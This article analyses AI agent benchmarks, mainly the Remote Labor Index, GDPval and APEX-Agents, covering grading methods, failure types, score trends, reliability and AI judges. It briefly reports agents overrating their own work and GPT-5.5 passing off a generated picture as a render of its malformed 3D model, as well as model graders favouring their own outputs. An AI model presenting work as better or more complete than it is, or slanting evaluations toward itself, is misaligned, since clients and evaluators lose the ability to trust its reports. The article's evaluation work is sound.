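In one of the public projects, a client wants to redesign a flat and supplies a scanned official floor plan in metric units, photographs and some extra measurements. The designer has to return a clean CAD tracing of the original floor plan and three bathroom designs, each with at least three realistic images, a materials board and the 3D source files. The client also wants six furniture layouts with dimensions in feet and inches, and plans of the lighting, electrical points, floor finishes and toilet installation for the best layout. That comes to about 30 files, and a wall misplaced in the tracing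 will probably be misplaced in many of the others.

Another brief describes Mega Merge, a browser game in which identical falling objects combine into bigger ones. It has to follow simple physics, run on phones and desktop computers, play relaxing music and take up less than 5 megabytes. An agent can implement all of this and still produce a bad game. Someone would have to play the game to tell whether it is good.

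### How the evaluators grade a project

Evaluators first read the brief and look at the professional's files, so that they know what a successful result looks like. Then they open the agent's files in the same web-based viewer, which can display dozens of formats, from spreadsheets to 3D models. They give the agent's deliverable one of three ratings and explain the choice in writing:

1. It doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the professional's version, or its quality is so much lower that a reasonable client would not accept it.
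2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's version, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is also better overall than the professional's version.

The automation rate is the share of projects that get a 2 or a 3 from at least two of the three evaluators. Evaluators had up to 20 minutes per project and took 11.4 on average. Grading one agent on the whole index therefore takes at most about 137 hours, compared with more than 1,980 hours per model for GDPval at launch. Grading is faster partly because evaluators can stop as soon as they find a flaw that makes the work unusable, and in the first round such flaws were usually easy to spot. Mazeika and colleagues expect grading to take longer as agents improve.

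The scale has no rating for work that a client would accept but that is clearly weaker than the professional's. Evaluators have to give such work a 1 or a 2, and those who read "as well as" strictly will give it a 1. The automation rate therefore probably counts some deliverables as failures even though a client in a hurry would have paid for them.

### Measuring progress when almost everything fails

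A rating of 1 covers both an empty folder and a near miss. If one agent returns five earbud clips in which the stem is slightly too thick, and another returns a single video that won't play, both fail and the automation rate treats them the same. If the next version of the first agent gets the stem right but makes the charging case look poorly made, it still scores zero.

Mazeika and colleagues therefore also calculate an Elo score from comparisons between agents. An evaluator sees two agents' deliverables for the same project, with the professional's version as a reference, and judges which is closer to what a reasonable client would accept and which has the higher overall quality. Quality decides the comparison if both agents succeeded at the project, and closeness to acceptance decides it otherwise. The researchers add comparisons with the professionals' work and then calculate the ratings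 that best fit all the results.

The scale works like the one for GDPval-AA, except that it also rates human professionals. Their rating is fixed at 1,000, and an agent can pass it if evaluators come to prefer its work to theirs.

In the first round, Manus had 509 Elo points, Grok 4 had 468, ChatGPT agent 454, Sonnet 4.5 441, GPT-5 436 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411. With a 98-point lead over Gemini, Manus would be expected to have its work preferred by evaluators about 64 percent of the time. Their automation rates differ only because Manus completed six projects and Gemini two, which could easily be luck. The Elo comparison gives more information because it also uses the projects that both agents failed, which were nearly all of them.

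An Elo score is less useful for estimating how often a client would accept the work. Manus's 491-point deficit implies that it should do as well as the professionals on about 5.6 percent of projects, more than twice its actual automation rate of 2.5 percent. Mazeika and colleagues describe the two measures as fully compatible, but the figures differ, probably because each agent has only one rating, which has to fit its results against the other agents as well as against people.

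### What went wrong in the first round

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' written explanations from roughly 400 evaluations into four types of fault. A deliverable could have more than one.

| Fault | Share of deliverables | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes, robotic voice-overs, a working web game with amateurish graphics |
| Incomplete | 35.7% | An eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, missing source files |
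| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | Empty files, wrong formats |
| Inconsistent | 14.8% | A house whose appearance changes from one 3D view to the next |

The shares add up to 113.7 percent, so most deliverables had only one recorded fault. But evaluators could stop at the first serious flaw, and they could not judge the design of an empty file. Fixing every corrupted file would therefore not have made 17.6 percent of the projects acceptable, and in many cases would only have let evaluators judge the work inside.

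Many of these mistakes, such as an eight-second video that should have been eight minutes long, would have been obvious to anyone who opened the files. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the failures to agents' inability to check and correct their own work, especially in architecture, games and websites, where an agent has to look, listen and click to check its work. Sonnet 4.5 was the only agent prompted to take screenshots of its files and inspect them. GPT-5 improved on GDPval after a prompt made it check its pages as images, which suggests that this kind of instruction can help.

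The accepted projects were mostly creative work, especially sound and images, plus some writing and data collection. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and joined voice-overs to intro and outro music. They also did well on logos, reports and code for interactive charts. Manus completed a job that called for two Halloween-themed Facebook adverts combining the client's food photographs with a slogan, a 20 percent discount and a coupon code.

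Most of these jobs require one or two files, and software can produce the main part almost directly. An image generator can make a Halloween advert in one step, but no such tool makes a floor plan, a lighting plan and nine views of a bathroom that are all consistent with each other. The researchers also left most content writing out of the index because AI could already do many of those projects, so it includes little of the writing that language models do best.

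### From 6 accepted projects to 99

The table shows how the scores rose after the first round. The number of accepted projects is the automation rate multiplied by 240, rounded to the nearest whole project.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects accepted | Result published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | October 2025 |
| Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 | By July 2026 |
| Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 | By July 2026 |
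| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 | July 2026 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 | July 2026 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | July 2026 |
| Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 | By December 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 | By November 2026 |
| Opus 5.5 | 21.25% | 51 | By November 2026 |
| Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | November 2026 |

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard page gives no margin of error for these rates. Treating the 240 projects as a random sample of similar work gives a rough 95 percent range of 1 to 5 percent for Manus and 2 to 8 percent for Opus 4.6. These ranges overlap so much that Opus 4.6's four extra accepted projects are weak evidence of progress. Chance could also explain why Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model than most of those in the first round, got only three projects accepted. Fable 5's range is about 12 to 21 percent, so chance can't explain its lead over Manus.

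The leaderboard scores probably include the ten public projects, although according to the leaderboard page, Scale Labs calculates them from the 230 private ones. A rate of 4.17 percent matches 10 projects out of 240, but no whole number out of 230. Every other rate in the table also matches a whole number out of 240 but not out of 230, except Fable 5.2's 41.3 percent, which fits both 99 out of 240 and 95 out of 230. Developers could train on the ten public projects, which could distort a score of 10 accepted projects much more than a score of 99.

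In July, the Center for AI Safety published examples of the new models' work. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with its rectangular stone replaced by a pointed oval one, and realistic images of the ring in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were too crude and rounded for a jeweller to have delivered it. On a 60-second animated advert for a tree-care company, the newer models produced smoother movement that matched the voice-over better. None of the three Fable 5 deliverables that the Center showed would have been acceptable as finished work.

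GPT-5.5's attempt at the flat redesign included an attractive picture of the new bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model was a misshapen, untextured block. A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work, so evaluators have to open the 3D file as well.

#### Why Fable 5 has two scores

Some reports, including the AI research newsletter Import AI (2026), give Fable 5's score as 16.1 percent. The difference comes from 22 missing projects. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators could grade only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to the model, and they accepted 35 of these, or 16.1 percent. If Fable 5 had failed all the missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6 percent, still well ahead of Opus 4.8.

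The missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, so a large change in the score was unlikely. The later score of 15.8 percent corresponds to 38 accepted projects out of 240. If the earlier grades stayed the same, Fable 5 succeeded on three of the remaining 22, or about 14 percent.

#### The autumn models

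Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *The Looming Labor Cliff*, by the technology analyst Hinchcliffe (2026), reports that the model scored 41.3 percent in Anthropic's published comparison, nearly twice as much as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 had previously led the Scale Labs leaderboard with 21.25 percent.

The best score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, doubling roughly every three months. Hinchcliffe warns against extending this pace to 2030. The pace cannot last that long, because one more doubling would bring the score to about 83 percent and another would take it past 100.

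A score of 41 percent on these projects also doesn't mean that agents could do 41 percent of jobs. When the best scores were still in single digits, Brand and Burnham pointed out that the projects are well defined and largely self-contained, so even high scores would not mean that agents could take over whole digital professions.

### Time, money and software

The agents tested in July 2026 also had far better working conditions than those in the first round.

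| | First round, October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per project | One hour by default for agents with a desktop | Up to 24 hours |
| Spending limit | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Scaffold | A command-line scaffold, Scale AI's desktop scaffold, or the agent's own product | Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex CLI for OpenAI's, with mouse and keyboard control added |
| Software | General computer tools, with image, speech and video generators in the command-line scaffold | A Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications |
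| Graphics processor | None specified | An Nvidia A100 when a project needs one |
| Checking | The agent's own | A second agent reviews the work |

The extra time matters most for work that is slow for a computer as well as for a person, such as turning a 3D model into a video, where software has to calculate every frame. If the five earbud clips last five seconds each and run at 24 frames a second, they contain 600 frames, which would take ten hours to render at an assumed one minute per frame. No agent could finish that in an hour, even with a perfect model of the earbuds, but 24 hours would be enough. A graphics processor can also render each frame much faster.

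Professional software also changes how an agent can approach a project. It can build and light a 3D scene in Blender, draw a part to exact dimensions in FreeCAD, or write sheet music in MuseScore. The agents of 2025 could write scripts and install some tools themselves, but that used up part of a short session.

Raising the budget limit from $30 to $50 would probably have made little difference on its own. In the first round, agents spent an average of $2.34 per project and none reached the $30 limit. They stopped because they had submitted their work, often with faults that another look would have revealed, such as a video that was only eight seconds long.

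#### The critic agent

The Center for AI Safety added the second agent, the critic, because it had found that agents tend to overrate their own work. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the results with the brief. The first agent, the worker, revises its draft until the critic approves it or the money runs out.

On the tree-care advert, for example, a critic might point out that the video ends before the voice-over does, or that the company's name is unreadable in the last scene. The worker would fix these problems, and the next review might find a jerky movement to correct. Without the critic, the agent might have submitted its first draft. The loop gives the agent a reason to use more of its budget. The Center reports that the loop improved results, but doesn't give scores with and without it.

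However, the critic can only catch problems in what it is able to inspect. GPT-5.5 also had a critic, but its final files still included the fake picture of the bathroom. Finding the problem requires opening the 3D model in the right program and looking at its shape. Agents are still weak at using such software, and the Center says this is also why an AI judge it tried in place of people overrated the newest models.

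### How much of the rise comes from the models?

The July results can't show whether the models or the setup caused the improvement, because both changed at the same time. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all had the new setup, but the leaderboard lists Opus 4.6 only with Claude Cowork, an earlier Anthropic product for office work. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to run an old model in the new setup or a new model in the old one. If Opus 4.6 completed 20 projects when given a day's time, professional software and a critic, the setup would account for the whole rise from 10 to 20 between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, whereas if it still completed 10, the rise would be due to the newer model.

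The first round gives a hint of how much a scaffold can matter. GPT-5 completed four projects when it typed commands and two when it used a mouse and keyboard, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models could not yet take full advantage of a desktop. But that difference could be chance, and the two versions were only five Elo points apart. In July, every model's setup included desktop control, so either the models had become better at using it or the Center expected that they had.

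The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is the best evidence that the models themselves have improved. Both ran in Claude Code with the same software, time limit and critic loop, and Fable 5 completed 38 projects while Opus 4.8 completed 20. The Center gave Fable 5 three times the budget because it costs more per token, the unit of text developers pay for, and the Center wanted most projects to finish before the money ran out. The larger budget could still have given Fable 5 more chances to revise its work, so the 18 extra projects may not all be due to a better model.

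The increase from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is larger still, at 56 projects, but even here the model may not be the only thing that changed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a lower price than Fable 5.1's, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Under a fixed spending limit, a cheaper model can write more, check more and go through more rounds of criticism. If the limit was the same for both versions, the price cut alone would have let Fable 5.2 do more work on projects where Fable 5.1 reached the limit.

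The change in setup matters little to a client who wants to know what agents can do now, since the client would use the model together with its tools, but it matters a great deal for a forecast. Some of the gain from the new setup is a one-off, because an evaluator can replace a one-hour limit with a 24-hour limit only once. The first-round scores were also probably too low for the models of the time. If so, real progress since October 2025 has been slower than the rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent suggests. The change is easy to miss on the leaderboard, which in July ranked agents from both setups in a single list and still gave the old limit of $30 per project in its description of the method.

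## Why do the same models score high on one test and low on another?

In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9 percent of its comparisons on GDPval, which tests models on office assignments. In July, evaluators for the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects, accepted 15 of the same model's 240 projects, or 6.25 percent.

Other models show the same gap. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, won or tied 71 percent of the time on GDPval, but the Center for AI Safety lists it at 2.5 percent on the Remote Labor Index. A third test, APEX-Agents, comes from Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to help train and test AI. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) report in *APEX-Agents* that GPT-5.2 came second to Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 24.0 percent.

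Brand and Burnham compared the three tests in February 2026:

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | Mostly research and writing, from 44 occupations | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law | Mostly work with visual results, such as product art and video |
| Origin of the tasks | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them, and reviewers made them harder for AI | Real freelance projects |
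| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Much more than the task needs | Only what the task needs |
| Web access | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grading | Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's | An AI model checks the work against a list of criteria | Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

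The tests differ in so many ways that comparing total scores can't isolate a single cause of the gap. Results within each test are more useful because they show which kinds of task the models fail.

### Documents, pictures and 3D models

Most GDPval assignments end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The Remote Labor Index has more visual and audio work, partly because Mazeika and colleagues left out work that evaluators couldn't easily judge in a web viewer, such as the server side of a website. Brand and Burnham find its low scores unsurprising, since AI models are generally weaker at work involving images and sound than at text-only work.

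In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared results from nine existing benchmarks. In software, maths and science questions, the best models had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more. In visual computer use, where an agent looks at a screen and operates programs, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, often just a minute or two. They were growing about as fast, and METR estimated that computer use was roughly two years behind. That estimate is consistent with METR's finding that time horizons in software were doubling about every four months, since a factor of 50 is between five and six doublings, or about two years.

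METR warned that its figures for computer use were very uncertain. The figures relied heavily on OSWorld, a benchmark of short chores in ordinary desktop programs, and the OSWorld paper had traced 75 percent of agents' failures to inaccurate mouse clicks.

Agents have since become much better at such chores. According to Epoch AI, people completed about 73 percent of the OSWorld tasks, while the best agent in the spring of 2025 completed 42.5 percent. GPT-5.5 scores 78.7 percent on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark. Clicking in the wrong place therefore doesn't explain why such an agent fails 94 percent of freelance projects.

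The OSWorld tasks took people a median of 112 seconds, while the median project in the Remote Labor Index took 11.5 hours, about 370 times as long. Finding a menu is also much easier than deciding whether the prongs on a ring look right. The accepted projects from 2025 fit this explanation well, since for most of them software could make the main file almost directly from a description.

### Office work with stricter grading

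Difficulty with images and sound doesn't fully explain the low scores. GPT-5.2 scored below 24 percent on APEX-Agents, where about 90 percent of the tasks call for a written answer.

Investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote the benchmark's 480 tasks. In one, the agent has to decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under the EU's privacy law. The relevant documents are on a simulated company's computer system, along with files about an unrelated client and the privacy laws of other places. The benchmark has 33 such environments, which are deliberately messy, with duplicate files and half-finished projects.

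In APEX-Agents, an agent can fail by reading the wrong file, which is hardly possible in GDPval, where it gets only the files it needs. APEX-Agents also has stricter grading. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) explains that an automated judge checks each criterion separately, and the agent passes only if it meets them all. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a paper on agents for complex work, similarly describes GDPval as a test of the quality of a finished product and APEX-Agents as a test of sustained work under strict completion criteria.

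An agent could therefore do most of each task correctly and still get a low score. For example, an agent that met each of ten criteria 87 percent of the time would pass only about 25 percent of the tasks if its mistakes were independent.

Some of the low score comes from how Mercor chose and ran the tasks. The reviewers used AI models to make the tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how much this made the tasks less representative of real work. They also suspect the scaffold held the agents back. It gave them 79 tools, many of which only wrapped well-known programming libraries that the models probably already knew how to use. By February 2026 the best score was 30 percent, from Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and newer models have since scored higher.

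APEX-Agents shows that a model can do badly on office work if the files are messy and every detail has to be right. This matters for the Remote Labor Index too, since a client also expects every part of the job to be done.

### Every requirement at once

Suppose an agent has a 95 percent chance of meeting each requirement of a project, regardless of whether it meets the others. If the project has 10 requirements, the agent's chance of meeting all of them is 0.95^10, or 60 percent. With 20 requirements the chance is 36 percent, and with 50 it is 8 percent.

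On a project with 20 requirements, this agent would make one mistake on average. An expert comparing its work with a professional's might well prefer it, especially if the professional had also made a mistake. A client who needs all 20 requirements met would reject it almost two-thirds of the time. The same work could therefore have a high win-or-tie rate and a low acceptance rate.

A small improvement on each requirement can also produce a large rise in the score. On a project with 30 requirements, an agent that meets each one 91 percent of the time will meet all of them about 6 percent of the time, which is close to GPT-5.5's score on the Remote Labor Index. An agent that meets each one 97 percent of the time will meet all of them about 40 percent of the time, which is close to Fable 5.2's score. Cutting mistakes by two thirds therefore gets nearly seven times as many projects accepted.

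Real mistakes are rarely independent or equally likely, however. Here are four imaginary agents, each of which meets 95 percent of requirements overall on projects that have 20:

| Pattern of mistakes | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| Every requirement is equally hard, and mistakes are independent | 36% |
| Half the projects suit the agent (99% per requirement) and half don't (91%) | 48% |
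| Nineteen requirements are easy (99%) and one is very hard (19%) | 16% |
| The agent gets either everything right or everything wrong | 95% |

The simple calculation is too pessimistic when mistakes come from the same source. A misplaced wall in a floor plan is one mistake that can spoil ten other drawings, and an agent that draws the wall correctly has probably got all ten right. An agent that reviews its work can also correct a mistake before the client sees it, and the evaluators judge each project as a whole instead of counting requirements.

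One very hard requirement can make an agent fail a whole project. A public project in the Remote Labor Index requires a new arrangement of *Singing in the Rain* for specified instruments, and the client supplies only a link to a recording. An agent could format the score perfectly and still fail because it misheard the tune. The Center for AI Safety lists transcribing music among the jobs that skilled people do quickly and current models can't do.

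SWE-Lancer is a reason not to rely too heavily on all-or-nothing grading as an explanation. Its coding tasks also require a patch to pass every test, yet the best published score is 81.4 percent. Programming is unusual in that an agent can run the code, read the error message and try again, so it often finds mistakes before submitting.

### Seeing and hearing the result

On the Remote Labor Index, an agent often gets no error message when something is wrong. A badly proportioned 3D model is still a valid file, and so is an animation in which a character's arm passes through a wall. The agent has to notice the problem by looking or listening.

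GDPval also requires some checking, but of a much simpler kind, because the agent only has to look at the pages of a report. When Patwardhan and colleagues had GPT-5 do this and made other changes, its win rate rose by five percentage points, a small gain next to a gap of almost 79 points.

Checking a browser game means playing it. A person can do this quickly, but the Center says that playtesting a real-time game is also still beyond current models. An agent that sees the game as a series of screenshots and pauses to think after each one can't tell whether the controls feel slow or the difficulty rises too quickly.

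The July results suggest that making an agent check its work more often isn't enough by itself, since GPT-5.5 scored 6.25 percent even with a critic agent reviewing its drafts.

Scores also depend on the software agents use. In the first round, the command-line scaffold steered agents towards particular media generators, including Google's Veo 3 for video. Brand and Burnham point out that this made scores depend partly on Veo's weaknesses, such as its trouble with drawing legible text. An advert with a misspelled slogan could fail even if the agent had planned it well. Professional programs give agents more control if they can operate them, but the Center considers this the weakest skill of today's agents.

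This is probably the best explanation for the gap between GDPval and Remote Labor Index scores, because it accounts for both the kinds of projects that fail and the faults that evaluators report. It also overlaps with the all-or-nothing grading explanation, because an agent that can't see its mistakes will leave more of them in the final files, and one serious mistake is enough for a rejection on the Remote Labor Index.

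### Longer projects aren't harder

Task length doesn't explain the difference in scores very well. The average project in the Remote Labor Index takes a person four times as long as the average GDPval assignment, but APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three tests and the middle score. Within the Remote Labor Index, the Center found that success stays flat or rises slightly as the human working time goes up.

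On GDPval, the win rates of the 2025 models fell steadily as assignments got longer. On the other test, length did not predict difficulty.

This has consequences for time horizons, which rest on the assumption that a task that takes people longer is harder for AI. METR's model can be written in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

Odds of success = F ^ log₂(h ÷ t)

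Here h is the time horizon, t is the time the task takes a person, and F is the factor by which the odds of success fall each time the task's length doubles. On METR's software tasks, F is about 1.8. A model with a two-hour time horizon has a 50 percent success rate on a two-hour task, which is odds of 1. On a four-hour task the odds fall to 1 ÷ 1.8, a success rate of 36 percent, and on an eight-hour task the rate is 24 percent.

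If task length doesn't affect success, F is 1 and the formula gives a success rate of 50 percent for every task, whatever h is. The formula therefore can't describe a model that succeeds on 6 percent of projects regardless of their length. METR doesn't calculate a time horizon when F is below about 1.28 for most models, because the link between length and success is too weak.

The Center reports the automation rate and not a time horizon because its results don't fit the time horizon formula. If F were 1.8, as it is for software, and every project took the median 11.5 hours, GPT-5.5's overall score would give a time horizon of about half an hour. The formula would then predict that GPT-5.5 completes about 18 percent of three-hour projects and less than 2 percent of 60-hour ones. The Center found no such decline, so the half-hour figure would be meaningless.

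METR suggests that length predicts difficulty only in fields where longer tasks have more steps that can go wrong. In tests of video understanding, a longer video adds few steps because the question at the end is just as short, and the video's length hardly affects the success rate. Many of the hours in a freelance project probably also add little difficulty for a model. A person may spend a whole day drawing a tree's leaves, which a model can produce in a minute.

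The line may also be flat because longer projects more often involve types of work that AI is good at. The Center gives digital art and coding as examples of work that takes people hours but current models minutes. If longer projects include more of this work, success could fall with length within each type and still look flat across the whole index. Settling this would require breaking down success by both length and type.

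Even in software, the time a task takes people doesn't track its difficulty for AI evenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

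The flat line also casts doubt on the idea that agents fail mainly because projects have many requirements. If they did, and longer projects had more requirements, the longest projects should have the lowest acceptance rate. Either a project's hours are a poor guide to its number of requirements, or most projects fail because of one or two things the agent can't do at all. The *Singing in the Rain* project would be an example of the second possibility.

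### Preferred or accepted

GDPval's graders say which of two deliverables they prefer, while the Remote Labor Index's evaluators decide whether a client would accept the work. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the Index's automation rate also requires the AI's deliverable to be at least as good as the professional's. Brand and Burnham treat the automation rate as comparable to GDPval's win-or-tie rate, and the Center describes its pass rate as a "win-or-tie against the human deliverable".

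GDPval's scores would probably have been higher if its graders had judged only whether the work was good enough to use, because on office assignments it is harder to match a professional than to produce something acceptable. GPT-5 won 39 percent of its comparisons in 2025, but the experts' second review of its losses implies that at least 82 percent of its deliverables were usable, assuming the winning ones were too.

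So the choice between preference and acceptance doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 does so badly on freelance projects. How graders weigh faults may matter more. In a comparison, better layout can make up for a missing detail, but an evaluator thinking as a client may reject a video with excellent animation because the last ten seconds are silent.

### Missing information

Little of the gap between these two tests can come from the AI not knowing what an employee knows, which is a common explanation for AI's disappointing results at work. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both give the model the information it needs and little else. A few briefs leave details open, such as the length of the earbud clips, but most of the faults that evaluators recorded, including crude drawings and missing files, weren't caused by unclear instructions.

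Missing information is a much better explanation for the gap between all such tests and ordinary jobs. GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when it was given shorter instructions, and OpenAI describes its benchmark as a test of "well-specified knowledge work".

Epoch AI used email to show how much a worker's instructions leave out. Language models can write a decent email in seconds, and most emails take a person far less than an hour, yet people still write their own. The author went through emails received over the previous year and asked why AI hadn't answered them. To reply to one about a possible job, an AI would have to know whether the author wanted the job and when the author was free to talk. To follow up on a project, it would need to know what people had said in an earlier conversation. People build up this knowledge over months, and nobody writes it down in a brief.

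The level of reliability required also matters. Discussing METR's first results, Epoch AI noted that a time horizon of one hour at a 50 percent success rate shrank to about 15 minutes at 80 percent. In January 2026, one of the METR study's main authors wrote that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98 percent of the time, particularly when mistakes are costly or hard to spot.

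*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) offers some evidence of the gap's size by comparing time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on AI use inside their own companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Missing information is only one possible cause of the gap, since work inside a company is also less well defined and harder to check than benchmark tasks.

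### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that these results are part of a broader "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended tasks. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use checkable tasks, on which progress has been rapid. In their own project, agents wrote complete research papers, which expert reviewers rejected.

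The difference has to do with how models are trained. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and the training process rewards the successful ones. This works well if a program can tell which attempts succeeded, as it can for code and mathematics. It is much harder if success is a matter of judgement or takes months to become clear. The METR author wrote in January that developers can train models on anything a program can grade, so automatically graded benchmarks tend to overestimate real-world performance.

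METR has since added more open-ended work to its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, models had to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

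The distinction between work a program can check and work people must judge explains the contrast between programming benchmarks and freelance projects better than the contrast between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. People have to grade the work in both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, because neither a good nursing plan nor a good logo has one correct form. But the difference is a matter of degree. A simple program can check whether a spreadsheet's totals add up, whether a report has the right number of pages and whether its figures match the source files, but a simple program can't check whether an engagement ring looks elegant. Developers can train a model on the checks a program can do, and OpenAI had already raised GPT-5's score on GDPval with additional training before it launched the benchmark.

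The low scores are rising quickly, which is the main objection to the idea of a growing gap. The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 15.8 percent in July 2026 to 41.3 percent in November. In autumn 2025, the best GDPval score was about 45 points higher than the best Remote Labor Index score. The gap was almost 79 points for GPT-5.5, but it can't be more than 59 points for Fable 5.2, even if it won or tied every GDPval comparison. By this measure, the gap grew for a while and then began to shrink, although part of the rise in the automation rate came from better tools and more time.

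Supporters of the chasm argument could reply that these projects aren't very open-ended. A client has already decided what to make, written it down and supplied the materials, and the evaluators have a finished example for comparison. Designing a useful evaluation is more open-ended, because nobody can tell the model in advance what a good one looks like. Progress on freelance projects is therefore weak evidence that models will soon be good at such work. In November, models still produced no useful results on METR's version of it.

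## How far can the grading and the choice of projects be trusted?

Human grading is slow and expensive for both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety reported trying to have an AI grade the freelance projects instead.

### An AI judge

The judge was itself an agent built on a leading model. It inspected the AI's files and the professional's files in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center first tuned it on four models that people had already graded: Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max. Evaluators had accepted 3.3 percent of those models' deliverables, so the Center set the judge's acceptance threshold to give about the same rate. It then ran the judge with the same threshold on two newer models.

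| | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) |

The match in the first row results from the tuning. For GPT-5.5, people had rejected at least 28 of the 43 projects the judge accepted, and for Opus 4.8, at least 25 of 45. Other reasonable thresholds gave similar errors.

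The judge was much better at ranking the models. Its order had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the human order, where 1 would mean the two were identical. The correlation is based on only six models, but the judge did place both new models well above the older ones. That makes AI judges more suitable for rankings such as GDPval-AA, which only compares models with each other, than for estimating how much work a client would accept.

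The Center's explanation is that judging a project takes the same skills as doing it. Its example is the bathroom "render" that GPT-5.5 produced for the flat redesign. A render is supposed to be a picture of the 3D model, but GPT-5.5 made this one with an image generator, and the 3D model itself was malformed. A judge that can't reliably operate the 3D program will go by the picture and miss the substitution.

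This may also be why the judge did worst on the newest models. Many of the older agents' failures were obvious. Newer agents hand in files that look finished and have mistakes that are harder to find, so a threshold tuned on crude failures lets too much flawed work through. The Center could retune the judge on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but the same problem could recur with the next model.

### GDPval's automated grader

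OpenAI's automated judge for GDPval agrees with human experts 65.7 percent of the time, and the experts agree with each other 70.8 percent of the time. The gap looks small, but it depends on how Patwardhan and colleagues define agreement. A grader's verdict counts as 1 if the AI's deliverable wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it loses. For two graders with verdicts H and A,

Agreement = 1 − |H − A|

averaged over all the deliverables. A win and a tie therefore count as half an agreement. Two graders who chose among the three verdicts at random would score 55.6 percent. The experts are about 15 points above that level and the automated grader about 10, so it captures only two thirds of the experts' agreement beyond chance.

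The grader is based on GPT-5, and it agrees less with experts when it grades work by strong OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses. They also excluded 12 of the 220 public assignments because the grader could not handle them reliably. The grader has no internet access, can run only Python code, and has trouble with sounds other than speech.

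The experts' own agreement rate of 70.8 percent isn't very high either. If their disagreement is random, it pulls win rates towards the middle, which makes weak models look better than they are and strong ones look worse.

### How often human evaluators agree

Mazeika and colleagues report much higher agreement among evaluators for the Remote Labor Index, 94.4 percent on the automation rate. But nearly all the deliverables failed, and evaluators who reject almost everything will agree most of the time even if they ignore the work. If two evaluators each reject 97 percent of projects at random, they both reject 94.09 percent (0.97²) and both accept 0.09 percent (0.03²), so they agree 94.2 percent of the time.

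The paper's appendix isn't enough to tell how much better than chance the real evaluators were. The researchers revised the evaluators' instructions and checked their work until agreement reached at least 85 percent on a random subset of projects, and the final instructions brought it to 94.4 percent. They give no formula for this figure and no correction for chance. Scale Labs describes the agreement as "achieved using a majority vote from three independent evaluators", which doesn't make clear whether the figure compares individual evaluators or something else.

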